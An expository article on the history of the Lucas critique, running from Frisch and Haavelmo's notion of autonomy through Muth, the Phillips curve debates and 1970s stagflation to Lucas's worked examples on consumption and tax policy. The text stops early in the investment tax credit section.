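# The Lucas critique: why models fail when policy changes the behaviour they describe

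## Structural and reduced-form relations: the early warnings, 1938–1962

The Lucas critique is the argument in economics that statistical relations estimated under one government policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when they understand that the policy has changed. The American economist Robert Lucas gave it its best-known form in 1976.

A common illustration is Fort Knox, the heavily guarded depository in Kentucky that holds much of the United States' gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, so an analyst who compared the yearly budget for guards with the yearly number of robberies would find no relation, since robberies stay at zero when the budget changes. Thieves stay away because of the guards and would reconsider if the guards left, so it would be absurd to conclude from these figures that the government could dismiss the guards and save the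 money. To predict what would happen at an unguarded vault, the analyst would have to know how much thieves want the gold and how they weigh the risk of capture, and the robbery statistics measure neither.

Economists had worried about this kind of mistake for almost forty years before Lucas, as he acknowledged. They worked out most of the vocabulary the debate still uses, but they had no account of how people's expectations respond to policy.

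### A subsidy, a forecast and two policy rules

Suppose a government subsidises firms that buy machinery, and the subsidy varies from year to year around a normal level. Call its distance from that level x. Firms that order machines this year collect the subsidy next year, so their orders y (again measured from a normal level) depend on the subsidy they forecast:

y(t) = b × forecast of x(t+1)

The number b describes the firms: how strongly they want to expand and what it costs them. The government, for its part, sets the subsidy by the formula

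x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + noise

where the noise is an unpredictable yearly disturbance that averages zero and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how long a high or low subsidy tends to last. A stable formula of this sort, by which a policymaker sets an instrument in response to the state of the economy, is a *policy rule*. A *policy regime* is a period during which one policy rule is in force and people expect it to stay in force.

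Firms that know the rule will forecast next year's subsidy as ρ times this year's. Their orders are therefore y(t) = bρ x(t), and a statistician who plots orders against the current subsidy will find a straight line with slope bρ. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the slope is 0.9. If the government then changes ρ to 0.2, so that high subsidies fade quickly, the true slope falls to 0.2 even though b is still 1. In a year when the subsidy is 10 units above normal, the old equation predicts orders of 9, which is 4.5 times the actual orders of 2. Collecting more data from the first regime would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the old slope.

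The slope bρ is the coefficient of a *reduced-form relation*, an estimated relation between observed variables whose coefficients combine people's aims and constraints (here b) with their expectations about policy (here ρ). A *structural relation* is one that stays the same under a stated class of policy changes. The equation y = b × forecast is structural for changes in ρ.

How far the slope moves depends on how firms forecast. Under *adaptive expectations*, they apply fixed weights to past values of the variable, for instance always forecasting 0.9 times this year's subsidy. If they did that, the slope would stay at 0.9 after the change and the old equation would still work. But with the subsidy at 10, firms would plan for 9 next year when the average outcome was 2, and they would keep overestimating in this way for as long as the regime lasted. *Rational expectations* is the assumption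 that people's forecasts equal the best forecasts available from the model and the information they have. Under that assumption, the weight drops to 0.2 when the rule changes.

During the first regime, both kinds of firm forecast 0.9 times the current subsidy and behave identically, so no test on the subsidies and orders of those years can tell them apart, however long the record. They behave differently only when the policy changes, which is when the government needs to know which kind it is dealing with.

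### Frisch and the notion of autonomy

Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist and the leading founder of the Econometric Society, came to the problem through statistics. Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer (2011), in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*, describe a letter of 1930 in which he proposed to treat an economy as a set of simultaneous equations, with as many equations as variables. He noticed that if the equations hold exactly, together they fix every variable, so the economist sees only a single point and cannot work out the equations' constants from it.

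Four years later Frisch described a related difficulty geometrically. If three variables satisfy two linear relations, each relation confines the observations to a plane, and together they confine them to the line where the planes cross. Infinitely many planes pass through any line, so no one can identify the original two from the data. When random errors scatter the points slightly off the line, a regression will still produce coefficients for some plane, but the errors determine which one. Frisch called much of the regression work of his day "nonsense" for this reason.

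In 1938 Frisch applied the point to the most ambitious econometric work of the time. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had, for the League of Nations, fitted a system of equations to business-cycle data and presented the result as a statistical test of theories of the cycle. Frisch hastily wrote a memorandum in response for a conference at Cambridge. The memorandum remained unpublished until Hendry and Morgan (1995) printed it with Tinbergen's reply in *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work was perhaps the most important step in business-cycle analysis for years, but he denied that it was a test of theory, because Tinbergen had more or less assumed that the relations he fitted were of the same nature as those in the theories.

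Frisch called a feature of the economy *autonomous* if it stays the same when other things change. A fitted curve might lack this autonomy, which is a reason to distrust it even when it fits well. But the concept does not by itself identify which relations will change when a government adopts a new rule, and Frisch had no theory of forecasting that would have let him work this out.

### Haavelmo's throttle and his bankers

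Haavelmo (1944), Frisch's student and assistant, made the idea exact in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. He took the term "autonomy" from the 1938 memorandum and explained it with a car. If we record the car's top speed at each throttle position on a flat, dry road, we may get a very accurate relation, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car wears out or changes. The relation has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous, since they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

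Formally, a relation has a higher degree of autonomy when a larger share of possible structures satisfies it, by some measure of size or importance. The possible structures are all those that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. In the subsidy example, if the possible structures differ only in ρ, the equation y = b × forecast holds in all of them. With b = 1, the equation y = 0.9x holds only where ρ is 0.9.

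Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy from its persistence, since a relation can last for decades simply because nothing has disturbed it. He also saw why careful researchers are prone to confusing the two. Observed relations, he wrote, often turn out simpler than theory would suggest, so researchers discard the parts of the theory that seem unnecessary. They may later need those parts to explain why a relation broke down. For example, a statistician working under the first subsidy rule, where ρ never changes, would have no use for ρ and would sensibly leave it out.

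The same reasoning applies to systems of equations. An economist can solve a model with several structural equations so that each variable the model explains is expressed only in terms of variables given from outside. Econometrics textbooks call this solved version the reduced form, a narrower, technical use of the term. The reduced form describes the data as well as the original equations do. But if one original equation changes, the others stay the same, while every solved equation may change, because each may contain coefficients from the equation that changed.

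Haavelmo then worked through an economic policy example, using a simplified version of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's theory of interest and prices. Savers deposit money in banks and firms borrow from them. When banks lend more than savers deposit, prices rise in proportion to the extra credit. At the "normal" rate of interest, lending equals deposits. If banks charge more, they lend less than savers deposit and prices fall. At this stage of the example, banks are free to set any rate they like.

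Now suppose that for some years the banks follow a habit. To protect their liquidity they keep raising the rate while lending exceeds deposits, and keep lowering it while lending falls short. The interest rate then climbs whenever prices climb, and the data obey

speed of price rises = (k/c) × speed of interest-rate rises

where k describes how prices respond to credit and c describes the banks' habit. Anyone who took this relation for a causal law would conclude that banks can push prices up by raising the interest rate. If they tried it, and took the rate above its normal level, prices would fall. The relation depends on the habit, and a new interest policy abolishes the habit. Haavelmo added that no formal method can show which equation is the safe one to use. The choice rests on knowledge of how the economy works, and he called the construction of autonomous relations an art.

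This comes very close to the later critique, since the coefficient k/c contains a number that the policymaker chooses, just as bρ does. But the equations that Haavelmo treated as fundamental could also change with policy. Savers and firms in his model care about future prices, and he represented their expectations by the current rate of price rises with a fixed coefficient, which is a very simple form of adaptive expectations. If the banks adopted a rule that kept price rises brief, a sensible saver would read less into this year's rise, and the coefficient would shrink, just as 0.9 shrank to 0.2.

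He came closer to the Lucas critique in the early 1960s, in a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He suggested that the link between the past and the future under "a new economic regime" may be the value of a parameter, not the expected value of y for a given x. In the subsidy example, the parameter b stays the same while the expected value of y at x = 10 falls from 9 to 2.

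### Marschak, Hurwicz and the question "structural for what?"

The Cowles Commission, a research group based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955, turned these ideas into a research programme. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the group with the notion of "policy invariant" parameters and with working out what is needed to forecast the effects of untried policies. He also judges that the group found the programme hard to carry out with real data.

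Jacob Marschak directed the commission from 1943 to 1948. In a 1953 essay he asked how much an economist has to know to give useful advice, and answered with the example of a monopolist who pays a tax. In a simplified version, a firm with no production costs can sell q units at a price of 100 − q and pays a tax of 20 on each unit. Its profit is 80q − q², which peaks at 1,600 when it sells 40 units. If the tax stays at 20, the firm does not need economic theory. It can try various outputs, fit a curve to the resulting profits and choose the output at which the curve peaks. It does not need to know that the 80 in its curve is the 100 from the demand equation minus the tax of 20.

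If the tax rises to 40, the fitted curve still has its maximum at 40 units and a profit of 1,600, but selling 40 units now earns only 800. The firm's best choice is to sell 30 units and earn 900. To work this out before the tax changes, the firm has to know how the tax enters its profit, so that it can subtract another 20 per unit from the old curve. It still does not need to know the 100. Marschak's lesson was that the knowledge required depends on the change being considered, and that many decisions require much less than the full structure.

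The monopolist in this example knows the tax, so it doesn't have to forecast next year's tax from a policy rule or change how it forecasts when the rule changes. Marschak was interested in such questions elsewhere. The memoir *Jacob Marschak* dates his most distinctive contributions, including those on uncertainty and the economics of information, to the years after 1948.

In a 1962 paper, Leonid Hurwicz, who had commented on the 1944 manuscript while at Cowles, argued more generally that whether a relation is structural depends on which interventions are being considered. An equation is structural relative to a class of changes if it remains unchanged under every change in that class.

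The subsidy example supports him. Suppose the government leaves ρ at 0.9 but doubles the size of the yearly noise. Firms still forecast 0.9 times the current subsidy, and the reduced-form equation y = 0.9x still holds, so it is structural relative to changes in the size of the noise. The equation y = b × forecast survives any change in ρ, but it would fail if the government taxed the firms' profits in a way that altered b. Calling an equation "structural" is therefore not enough without saying which changes it survives. A participant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* similarly asked that anyone presenting a model routinely specify its intended domain of validity.

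Hurwicz's definition settles what "structural" means, but not how to tell, before a policy changes, which relations are structural. Where people act on forecasts, doing so requires a theory of how they forecast.

### Muth's hypothesis

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Individual forecasts may differ widely and events will surprise everyone, but for a given set of information, the forecasts centre on what the theory predicts.

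He started with a puzzle about farm prices called the cobweb cycle. As the blog Uneasy Money points out, he worked throughout with models of a single market. Suppose the price of a crop is 120 less the quantity harvested, and farmers plant half a unit for every unit of price they expect. If they expect last year's price to continue, and last year's price was 100, they plant 50 and the price falls to 70. They then plant 35, and it rises to 85. The price swings above and below 80 by smaller and smaller amounts, and the farmers' forecasts are alternately too high and too low. A farmer who noticed the pattern could profit from it. Only a forecast of 80 turns out to be correct, because farmers who expect 80 plant 40, which makes the price 80.

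Muth drew three claims from the hypothesis. First, information is scarce and the economy generally does not waste it. Second, a published forecast will make little difference to events unless it contains inside information, because people have already taken public information into account. Third, the way people form expectations depends specifically on the structure of the system they live in. Econometricians had lacked this third claim. If the policy rule is part of the system, a new rule changes people's forecasts and therefore every coefficient that depends on them. In the subsidy example, this is why the forecasting weight equals ρ for any value of ρ.

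The hypothesis specifies where expectations end up but not how people get there, a weakness that matters for any newly announced policy. According to Uneasy Money, Friedrich Hayek had conceded in 1937 that economists had no theoretical explanation of how correct expectations come about, only an impression that markets tend towards equilibrium. Firms facing the new subsidy rule might take one year or ten to learn that ρ is now 0.2, and while they were learning, the right slope would lie somewhere between the old and new slopes.

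According to Regulation's *Remembering Man Behind Rational Expectations* (2006), one referee thought the paper unimportant and opposed publishing it, and about ten years passed before other economists began to see its importance.

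## The Phillips curve as a policy trade-off, 1958–1975

While most economists overlooked Muth's paper, many of them based policy advice on the *Phillips curve*, an estimated relation between unemployment (or output) and wage or price inflation. The relation left out expectations. It fitted almost a century of British data, but it broke down in the United States around 1970, shortly after two economists had explained why it would.

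### Six averages and a curve

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, argued that wages, like other prices, rise faster when demand is high. Employers who are short of workers outbid one another, but workers resist wage cuts even when jobs are scarce. He therefore expected wages to rise quickly when unemployment was low and fall only slowly when it was high.

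He fitted his curve to British figures for 1861–1913. He sorted the years into six groups by their unemployment rate and averaged unemployment and wage growth within each group. Since each group mixed years of rising and falling unemployment, the averaging tended to cancel the effect of the direction in which unemployment was moving. The curve he drew through the six averages was

wage growth = 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394) − 0.9

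with both variables in per cent. Wages are constant at 5.5% unemployment, rise by about 2.8% a year at 2%, and rise by 8.7% at 1%.

Phillips then compared the curve with later years without refitting it. In 1925–29, unemployment averaged 10.94% and wages fell by 0.60% a year, compared with a fall of 0.56% on the curve. The years 1953–57 lay almost exactly on the curve once he related wages to unemployment seven months earlier. He allowed for an exception that matters for the 1970s, when a very rapid rise in import prices could push up the cost of living and start a spiral of wages and prices. In 1951, after sterling's devaluation and the outbreak of the Korean War, wages rose by 10.5%, compared with 5.2% on the curve.

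If output per worker grows by 2% a year, wages can grow by 2% without raising the labour cost per unit of output. Phillips concluded that a government could keep prices stable with a little under 2.5% unemployment, though he called his conclusions tentative.

In Haavelmo's terms, the curve was remarkably persistent, but nobody had shown that it was autonomous. Phillips fitted it to years when Britain was on the gold standard and people had little reason to expect prices to keep rising. His data covered no period in which a government deliberately accepted inflation year after year to keep unemployment low.

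### An American menu

Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, looked for a similar relation in the United States. They plotted wage growth in manufacturing against unemployment and at first found "points all over the place". For example, wages rose in the 1930s despite mass unemployment. Most other years followed a rough pattern, but it shifted over time. Wages were steady at 4 or 5% unemployment in the 1900s and the 1920s, but after 1946 keeping them steady seemed to take about 8%.

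They then converted wage growth into price inflation, allowing for productivity growth of about 2.5% a year, and marked two points on the resulting curve:

- stable prices, with about 5.5% unemployment;
- 3% unemployment, with prices rising by about 4.5% a year.

Samuelson and Solow described the curve as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. They called their figures best guesses and limited them to the next few years. They warned that policy during those years might itself shift the curve. If a government held demand down, people might come to expect lower inflation, which would improve the choices available later. But long spells out of work might also leave more people unable to find jobs, which would make those choices worse. Samuelson and Solow left open whether creeping inflation would speed up.

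Economists still disagree about how contemporaries understood the curve. Humphrey (1986) writes that the price version was widely read as a stable and lasting menu of policy choices. Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, examined what economists wrote about Samuelson and Solow's paper during the 1960s and found that they did not see it as advocating inflation. Samuelson and Solow did warn that the curve could shift, but they had no theory of expectations that a government could have used to predict how far or how fast.

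### The trade-off in forecasting models

The trade-off also reached policymakers through the large forecasting models that economists were building of the whole economy, a route that owed less to the 1960 paper. These models had separate groups of equations for consumption, investment, and wages and prices. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas traced the first wage-price equations with a trade-off to the 1955 version of a model by Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger. Later forecasting models kept the idea largely unchanged, although their builders kept revising the terms of the trade-off. King and Watson (1994) describe a 1972 volume on price determination that brought together Keynesians, monetarists, academic model builders and researchers from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

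Economists estimated the effects of permanent inflation by running these models under a range of hypothetical policies. Each run produced an average inflation rate and an average unemployment rate, and a plot of the pairs was called a long-run Phillips curve. Economists used most of the major models this way to test the claim that permanent inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. Lucas called the results "uniformly negative" (quoted in David Glasner's *The Lucas Critique Revisited*).

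But all the runs used the same coefficients. If an economist had estimated them from years of low and fluctuating inflation, simulating permanent 6% inflation meant assuming that workers and firms would keep forming their expectations as they had in those years.

### Why only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment

Edmund Phelps attacked the trade-off in an article in August 1967, and Milton Friedman did so in his presidential address to the American Economic Association that December.

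Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, started from real wages, meaning wages measured by what they can buy. He argued that at any time there is some rate of unemployment at which the labour market puts no unusual upward or downward pressure on real wages. This *natural rate*, as he called it, depends on things like the cost of finding out about vacancies, the cost of moving, minimum wages and the strength of unions. It can change, and Friedman conceded that nobody had an accurate way to estimate it.

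Suppose prices have been stable and the central bank wants 3% unemployment when the natural rate is higher. It increases the money supply faster, and people spend more. Firms and workers have agreed wages expecting prices to stay stable. Selling prices respond first, so labour becomes cheaper for employers and they want to hire more workers. Workers still judge wage offers by the old prices and think real wages have gone up, so more of them accept jobs. Employment rises because employers and workers perceive the real wage differently.

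This cannot last once workers notice that prices are rising. They ask for higher wages, labour stops being cheap and unemployment returns towards its former level, even though the money supply is still growing at the faster rate. To hold unemployment at 3%, the central bank must create more inflation than workers now expect, and still more once they expect that. In Friedman's words, "there is always a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment", but no permanent one.

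His example was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75% a year. When the government brought inflation down to about 45%, still very high by most standards, unemployment rose sharply at first because wages kept climbing at a pace set by the earlier expectations.

In *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, Phelps (1967) put the same idea into a formal model. The whole curve moves up by one percentage point for each extra point of expected inflation, and expected inflation adjusts gradually towards actual inflation. If a government keeps inflation steady, expected inflation eventually matches it, and unemployment is at the same equilibrium level whatever the inflation rate. The long-run curve is therefore a vertical line on a graph with unemployment on the horizontal axis.

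Friedman and Phelps both had to explain why the curve had fitted past data so well. Friedman replied that the curve should be stable in any period when average inflation, and so expected inflation, was fairly constant. Phelps suggested that researchers had been estimating an average of several curves that lay close together, because expected inflation had varied only slightly. If they were right, the good fit was no evidence of a permanent trade-off.

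Phelps argued that a government could raise employment for a time by accepting more inflation, but that inflation would then be permanently higher. The best choice depended on how much society cared about the future, and it was not always to aim for the equilibrium rate. The length of the temporary gain therefore mattered. Friedman's personal judgment was that full adjustment to unexpected inflation takes a couple of decades and that the first effects last two to five years, which is long enough to tempt a government facing an election to accept more inflation.

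Friedman wanted the central bank to announce a steady rate of growth for the money supply and keep to it. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* argues that his real purpose was to make this case for rules over discretion, and that attacking policy based on the Phillips curve was far from his mind. Whatever his purpose, the argument about expectations supports rules, because a central bank that can lower unemployment only by surprising people has less to gain from deciding its policy afresh each year.

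### The test that the coefficients sum to one

Friedman and Phelps had made a claim about a number, and other economists quickly set out to measure it. In a simplified form, the relation is

inflation = α × expected inflation + (natural rate − unemployment)

where α measures how much of expected inflation workers and firms build into wages and prices. Friedman and Phelps held that α is 1. If it were only 0.5, permanent inflation of 6% would feed just 3 points into wage and price setting, and unemployment could stay 3 points below the natural rate for good.

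Nobody had a good record of what inflation people expected, so Robert Solow and James Tobin in 1968, and Robert Gordon in 1970, used a weighted average of past inflation instead, with weights that summed to one. The choice looks harmless, since it means that people who have seen 6% inflation for many years expect 6% next year. Because α multiplies this average, the fitted coefficients on past inflation sum to α, and economists only have to check whether that sum is one.

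Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, recall that these studies generally found a value below one. The researchers concluded that Friedman was only partly right: the long-run curve was steeper than the short-run curve, but not vertical.

Thomas Sargent argued in 1971, and Lucas in 1972, that the sum of the coefficients on past inflation depends on how persistent inflation has been, so a sum below one is not evidence of a permanent trade-off.

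Take an economy in which α really is 1 and the natural rate is 5%. The central bank has always let inflation die away, so that on average 0.7 of one year's inflation remains in the next. People who understand this expect 0.7 times last year's inflation, and their forecasts are right on average. The data then obey

inflation(t) = 0.7 × inflation(t−1) + (5 − unemployment(t))

An economist who estimates this equation will find a coefficient of 0.7. If he assumes that people expect last year's inflation to continue, he will conclude that α is 0.7 and that a permanent trade-off exists. For permanent inflation of 6%, he will calculate 6 = 4.2 + (5 − unemployment), which puts unemployment at 3.2%. The government can apparently keep unemployment 1.8 points lower for ever by accepting 6% inflation.

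If the government tries it, unemployment may well fall to 3.2% at first, while people still expect 4.2% inflation. But they will underestimate inflation by 1.8 points every year. Once they expect 6%, the true relation gives 6 = 6 + (5 − unemployment), so unemployment returns to 5%.

The size of the imaginary gain depends on the old policy. If 0.9 of each year's inflation had carried over into the next, the same economist would have calculated a gain of 0.6 points, and if all of it had carried over, no gain. Like ρ in the subsidy example, the 0.7 is a feature of the policy regime, but the economist has mistaken it for a fact about workers and firms.

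Hall and Sargent add that the early researchers could have measured the persistence of inflation in a companion equation and did not make full use of that evidence. The complaint is fair, but the companion equation is not enough on its own. An economy where people naively expect last year's inflation to continue, and α really is 0.7, can produce exactly the same data, as with the two kinds of firm in the subsidy example. To tell the two economies apart, an economist needs a direct measure of expectations or evidence from a different policy.

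In 1973, Lucas looked for evidence of the second kind by comparing countries. His study also examined how the variability of demand changes the curve's slope. According to Hall and Sargent, countries with high inflation did not have lower unemployment. The comparison is not decisive, because countries differ in many other ways that affect unemployment, but it is hard to reconcile with a large permanent trade-off.

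Another objection to using past inflation at all was that if a determined opponent of inflation takes over the central bank, people may reasonably expect inflation to fall by more than its history suggests. Sargent illustrated this with American football, where a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and often kicks it away on the last one. If the league cut the number of downs to three, any sensible fan would expect teams to start kicking on the third. A statistician relying only on records of past games would wrongly predict that they would still rarely do so.

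### Stagflation and its rival explanation

Economic conditions in the United States changed after 1965 in a way they had not during the period covered by the earlier data. The table shows annual average consumer price inflation and unemployment for selected years.

| Year | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1966 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1971 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
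| 1973 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1974 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1976 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1978 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

The figures for 1966 lie close to the 1960 curve. By 1969 inflation was higher than Samuelson and Solow had guessed even for 3% unemployment. In 1971 unemployment was above the 5.5% they had associated with stable prices, yet prices rose by 4.4%. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, writes that after Friedman's speech inflation rose first, and then inflation and unemployment rose together. People called this combination *stagflation*. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, report that monthly inflation figures peaked at 12% in December 1974 and at more than 14% in March 1980.

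The apparent success of this prediction is open to question. Goutsmedt and colleagues show that builders of Keynesian models, among them Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein, doubted that changes in behaviour under new policies explained stagflation, and looked for other causes. Food and oil prices are the obvious candidates. Food prices jumped in 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled between the autumn of 1973 and early 1974, then rose steeply again after the Iranian revolution of 1979.

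A shock of this kind can raise inflation and unemployment together without any change in policy regime. Suppose that people expect 3% inflation, actual inflation is 3% and unemployment is at its natural rate of 5%. Higher oil prices then add 4 points to inflation. If the central bank restrains spending enough to hold inflation to 5%, the relation becomes 5 = 3 + (5 − unemployment) + 4, and unemployment rises to 7%. Phillips had already allowed for something similar by making an exception for import prices. So we cannot tell whether Friedman and Phelps were right just from the rise in both inflation and unemployment in 1974.

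The timing helps to separate the two explanations. Oil and food prices fit the inflation peaks of 1974 and 1980 very well, and a change in expectations alone does not easily explain why inflation nearly doubled between 1973 and 1974. But oil and food prices cannot explain why the curve had already shifted by 1971, two years before the first oil shock. They also do not fully explain 1976. A single jump in the price of oil raises the general price level once, after which inflation should subside, yet by 1976 it had fallen only to 5.8%, with unemployment at 7.7%. Something must have kept wages and prices rising while so many people were out of work, and it was probably that people had come to expect inflation. The oil shock itself may have created some of that expectation, so the two explanations are not strict alternatives.

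As the inflation of the 1970s entered the data, the estimated sums of the coefficients on past inflation also rose towards one. This is consistent with Sargent's argument, since inflation was now lasting longer and people had reason to carry more of it forward into their forecasts. Workers who had ignored inflation at 2% might also have started paying attention at 6%, which would raise the sum too. Hall and Sargent report that economists came to accept that the curve shifts by the full amount of expected inflation. They cite Franco Modigliani and Lucas Papademos, writing in 1975, as early sceptics who were persuaded of at least a limited version of the idea. Some former sceptics renamed the natural rate the "non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment", or NAIRU.

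None of this evidence required expectations to be rational in Muth's sense, because the adaptive expectations in Phelps's model are enough to make the curve drift upwards when a government tries to exploit it. If a government credibly announced a new policy, people with adaptive expectations would revise their forecasts and wage demands only after inflation had moved, whereas people with rational expectations would revise them immediately.

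## Lucas's argument of 1976 and its three calculations

In April 1973, six months before the first oil shock, Lucas presented a paper at a conference in Rochester, New York. Goutsmedt and colleagues recount that the organiser, Karl Brunner, had asked him for a survey of the evidence on the Phillips curve. Lucas argued instead that simulations of the big forecasting models could not provide such evidence, and that the same problem affected any equation describing people who plan ahead. The paper appeared in 1976 as *Econometric Policy Evaluation*.

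Lucas wrote that most of his argument was implicit in the work of Friedman and Muth and in a 1921 book by Frank Knight, and that Marschak and Tinbergen had anticipated much of his criticism. He added a general statement of the problem and three worked examples, on consumption, investment and the Phillips curve. The examples matter because they use equations that economists trusted at the time.

### From θ to θ(λ)

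The standard method describes an economy by an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y stands for the state of the economy, such as output and prices. The variables in x come from outside the model and include the government's instruments, and ε stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, for instance how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists choose the form of F and estimate θ from past data. To compare two tax policies, they run the model twice, changing the path of x but keeping θ the same.

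Lucas objected to keeping θ the same. The numbers in θ summarise people's decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect x to do. A firm cannot work out its best investment plan without some view of how a tax will behave, so economists' estimates of θ reflect the view that firms held during the sample period. If economists then change the policy in the model but keep θ, they are assuming that firms will go on holding that view after it has become wrong.

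He proposed two equations in place of the one:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first is the policy rule, with parameters λ and random disturbances η. A change of policy is now a change in λ, which alters how the instruments in x behave and, because θ depends on λ, how people respond to them. The econometrician therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ), not just one value of θ. In the subsidy example, λ is ρ and θ(λ) is bρ, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the government changes its rule.

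Lucas condensed the argument into a syllogism. Econometric models consist of people's optimal decision rules, and those rules change systematically when the variables people forecast follow a different pattern. So any change in policy will systematically change the structure of the models.

The word "any" in Lucas's conclusion is too strong. Hurwicz's definition implies that some policy changes leave a given relation unchanged. For example, doubling the noise in the subsidy leaves the slope at 0.9. The syllogism also doesn't specify how much a relation changes. If ρ fell only from 0.9 to 0.88, the old equation would be wrong by about 2%, which would matter to few governments.

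### Why accurate forecasts prove little

The models Lucas criticised forecast well over short periods, and he praised them for it. Under the standard method, this would be a strong reason to trust them on policy as well, because if θ is fixed and the shocks are small, a model that predicts the next few quarters accurately will also be accurate about hypothetical policies.

But Lucas noticed that forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures for 1929–46 were available and the extreme years of the Depression and the war should have been especially informative. They often re-estimated their equations. They also adjusted their forecasts for recent errors. If an equation had overpredicted spending by 2 billion dollars for several quarters, they took 2 billion off its next prediction. Adjustments like this made the forecasts issued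 by the Wharton model's operators better than those from its published equations.

These habits make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a model in which θ moves by a small random step each period, so the best forecast gives recent observations more weight than old ones. Suppose the step has a standard deviation of 0.02 per quarter. A forecaster who knows today's θ will be only slightly wrong about next quarter's, but the variances of the steps add up. The standard deviation of the forecast error reaches 0.2 after 100 quarters and keeps growing without limit. The forecaster can therefore do well every quarter by following the drift and still know almost nothing about average unemployment under a permanent change of policy.

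Cooley and Prescott treated the drift as random. Lucas suspected that some of it came from people adapting to changes in the variables they were trying to forecast, though he accepted that new technology and other causes also contributed. If he was right, a new policy would move θ in a particular direction, and a forecaster who relied on past errors would discover the shift only after the policy was in place.

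### Consumption and the temporary tax

Lucas took his first example from Friedman's theory of consumption, which had been unusually successful with data. In this theory, households spend a fraction k of their *permanent income*, the constant yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven income they actually expect. If they value a dollar next year at β dollars today, then

permanent income = (1 − β) × [income now + β × income expected next year + β² × income expected the year after + …]

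Households therefore have to forecast their income. Muth had shown in 1960 that if income has a part that wanders slowly and a part that is purely temporary, the best forecast is the same for every future year. It is a weighted average of present and past incomes in which each weight is a constant fraction w of the one before. With w = 0.6, this year's income has a weight of 0.4, last year's 0.24, and so on. Putting this forecast into the formula gives an equation that an econometrician can estimate:

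consumption = k × [(1 − β) × income now + β × weighted average of incomes so far]

It will fit well for as long as incomes keep behaving in the same way.

Now let the government announce that it will pay each household an extra 1,000 dollars a year for ever. Permanent income goes up by 1,000 immediately. With k = 0.9, consumption rises by 900. The old equation treats the first payment like any other rise in income, much of which used to be temporary. With β = 0.95 and w = 0.6, it predicts only

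(1 − β) + β(1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43

of the true effect, or 387 dollars. Its prediction reaches 66% of the true effect in the second year and 79% in the third, as the payments gradually enter the average of past incomes.

In this case the error eventually disappears, but Lucas showed that it can also persist. Suppose the payment grows by 3% a year. Households that know this will spend more from the start because they expect larger payments later. The old equation averages past incomes without extrapolating their growth, so it predicts about 18% of the true effect in the first year and never more than 41%.

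A policy can also change the weights. If the government adds random yearly payments that average zero, this year's income predicts later income less well, and a sensible household will give it less weight. Doubling the variance of temporary income lowers that weight from 0.4 to about 0.3. Average consumption stays the same, but the old equation will mispredict how much it varies.

For a single payment of 1,000 dollars that everyone knows will not be repeated, the old equation overestimates the rise in consumption instead of underestimating it. Permanent income rises by 50 dollars and consumption by 45, but the equation again predicts a rise of 387 in the first year.

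The same reasoning applies to a temporary tax, such as the 10% surcharge that the US Congress added to income tax in June 1968 to restrain spending and inflation. The surcharge was due to expire a year later. A household that normally paid $1,000 in income tax would pay another $100 over a full year. Under Friedman's theory, it would cut its spending by $90 if it thought the surcharge was permanent, but by only $4.50 if it expected to pay for just one year. The old equation predicts a cut of $38.70.

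Robert Eisner made this point in 1969. Lucas cited him, without naming the 1968 surcharge, in reply to the practical defence that people change their behaviour slowly enough for the models' forecasts to remain usable a few quarters ahead. A temporary surcharge immediately raises the share of after-tax income that people spend. Where behaviour does change slowly, a government still has to take the later damage into account. Phillips curves, for example, had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of the late 1960s, but not the upward shift that followed.

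The surcharge did not obviously cool the economy, since in 1969 inflation was 5.5% and unemployment only 3.5%. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because the Federal Reserve eased monetary policy in the summer of 1968, believing the surcharge would restrain demand. The figure of 4.50 also assumes that households can draw on savings or borrow. A family that could do neither would have to cut its spending by the full 100, so the average response could have been larger or smaller than the old equation's 38.70, depending on how many such families there were.

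### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. It works best against recessions if firms think it is temporary, because they then have a reason to buy now. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such policies, in work that Lucas called an example of the state of the art at its best. But their method assumed that firms expect every tax change to be permanent.

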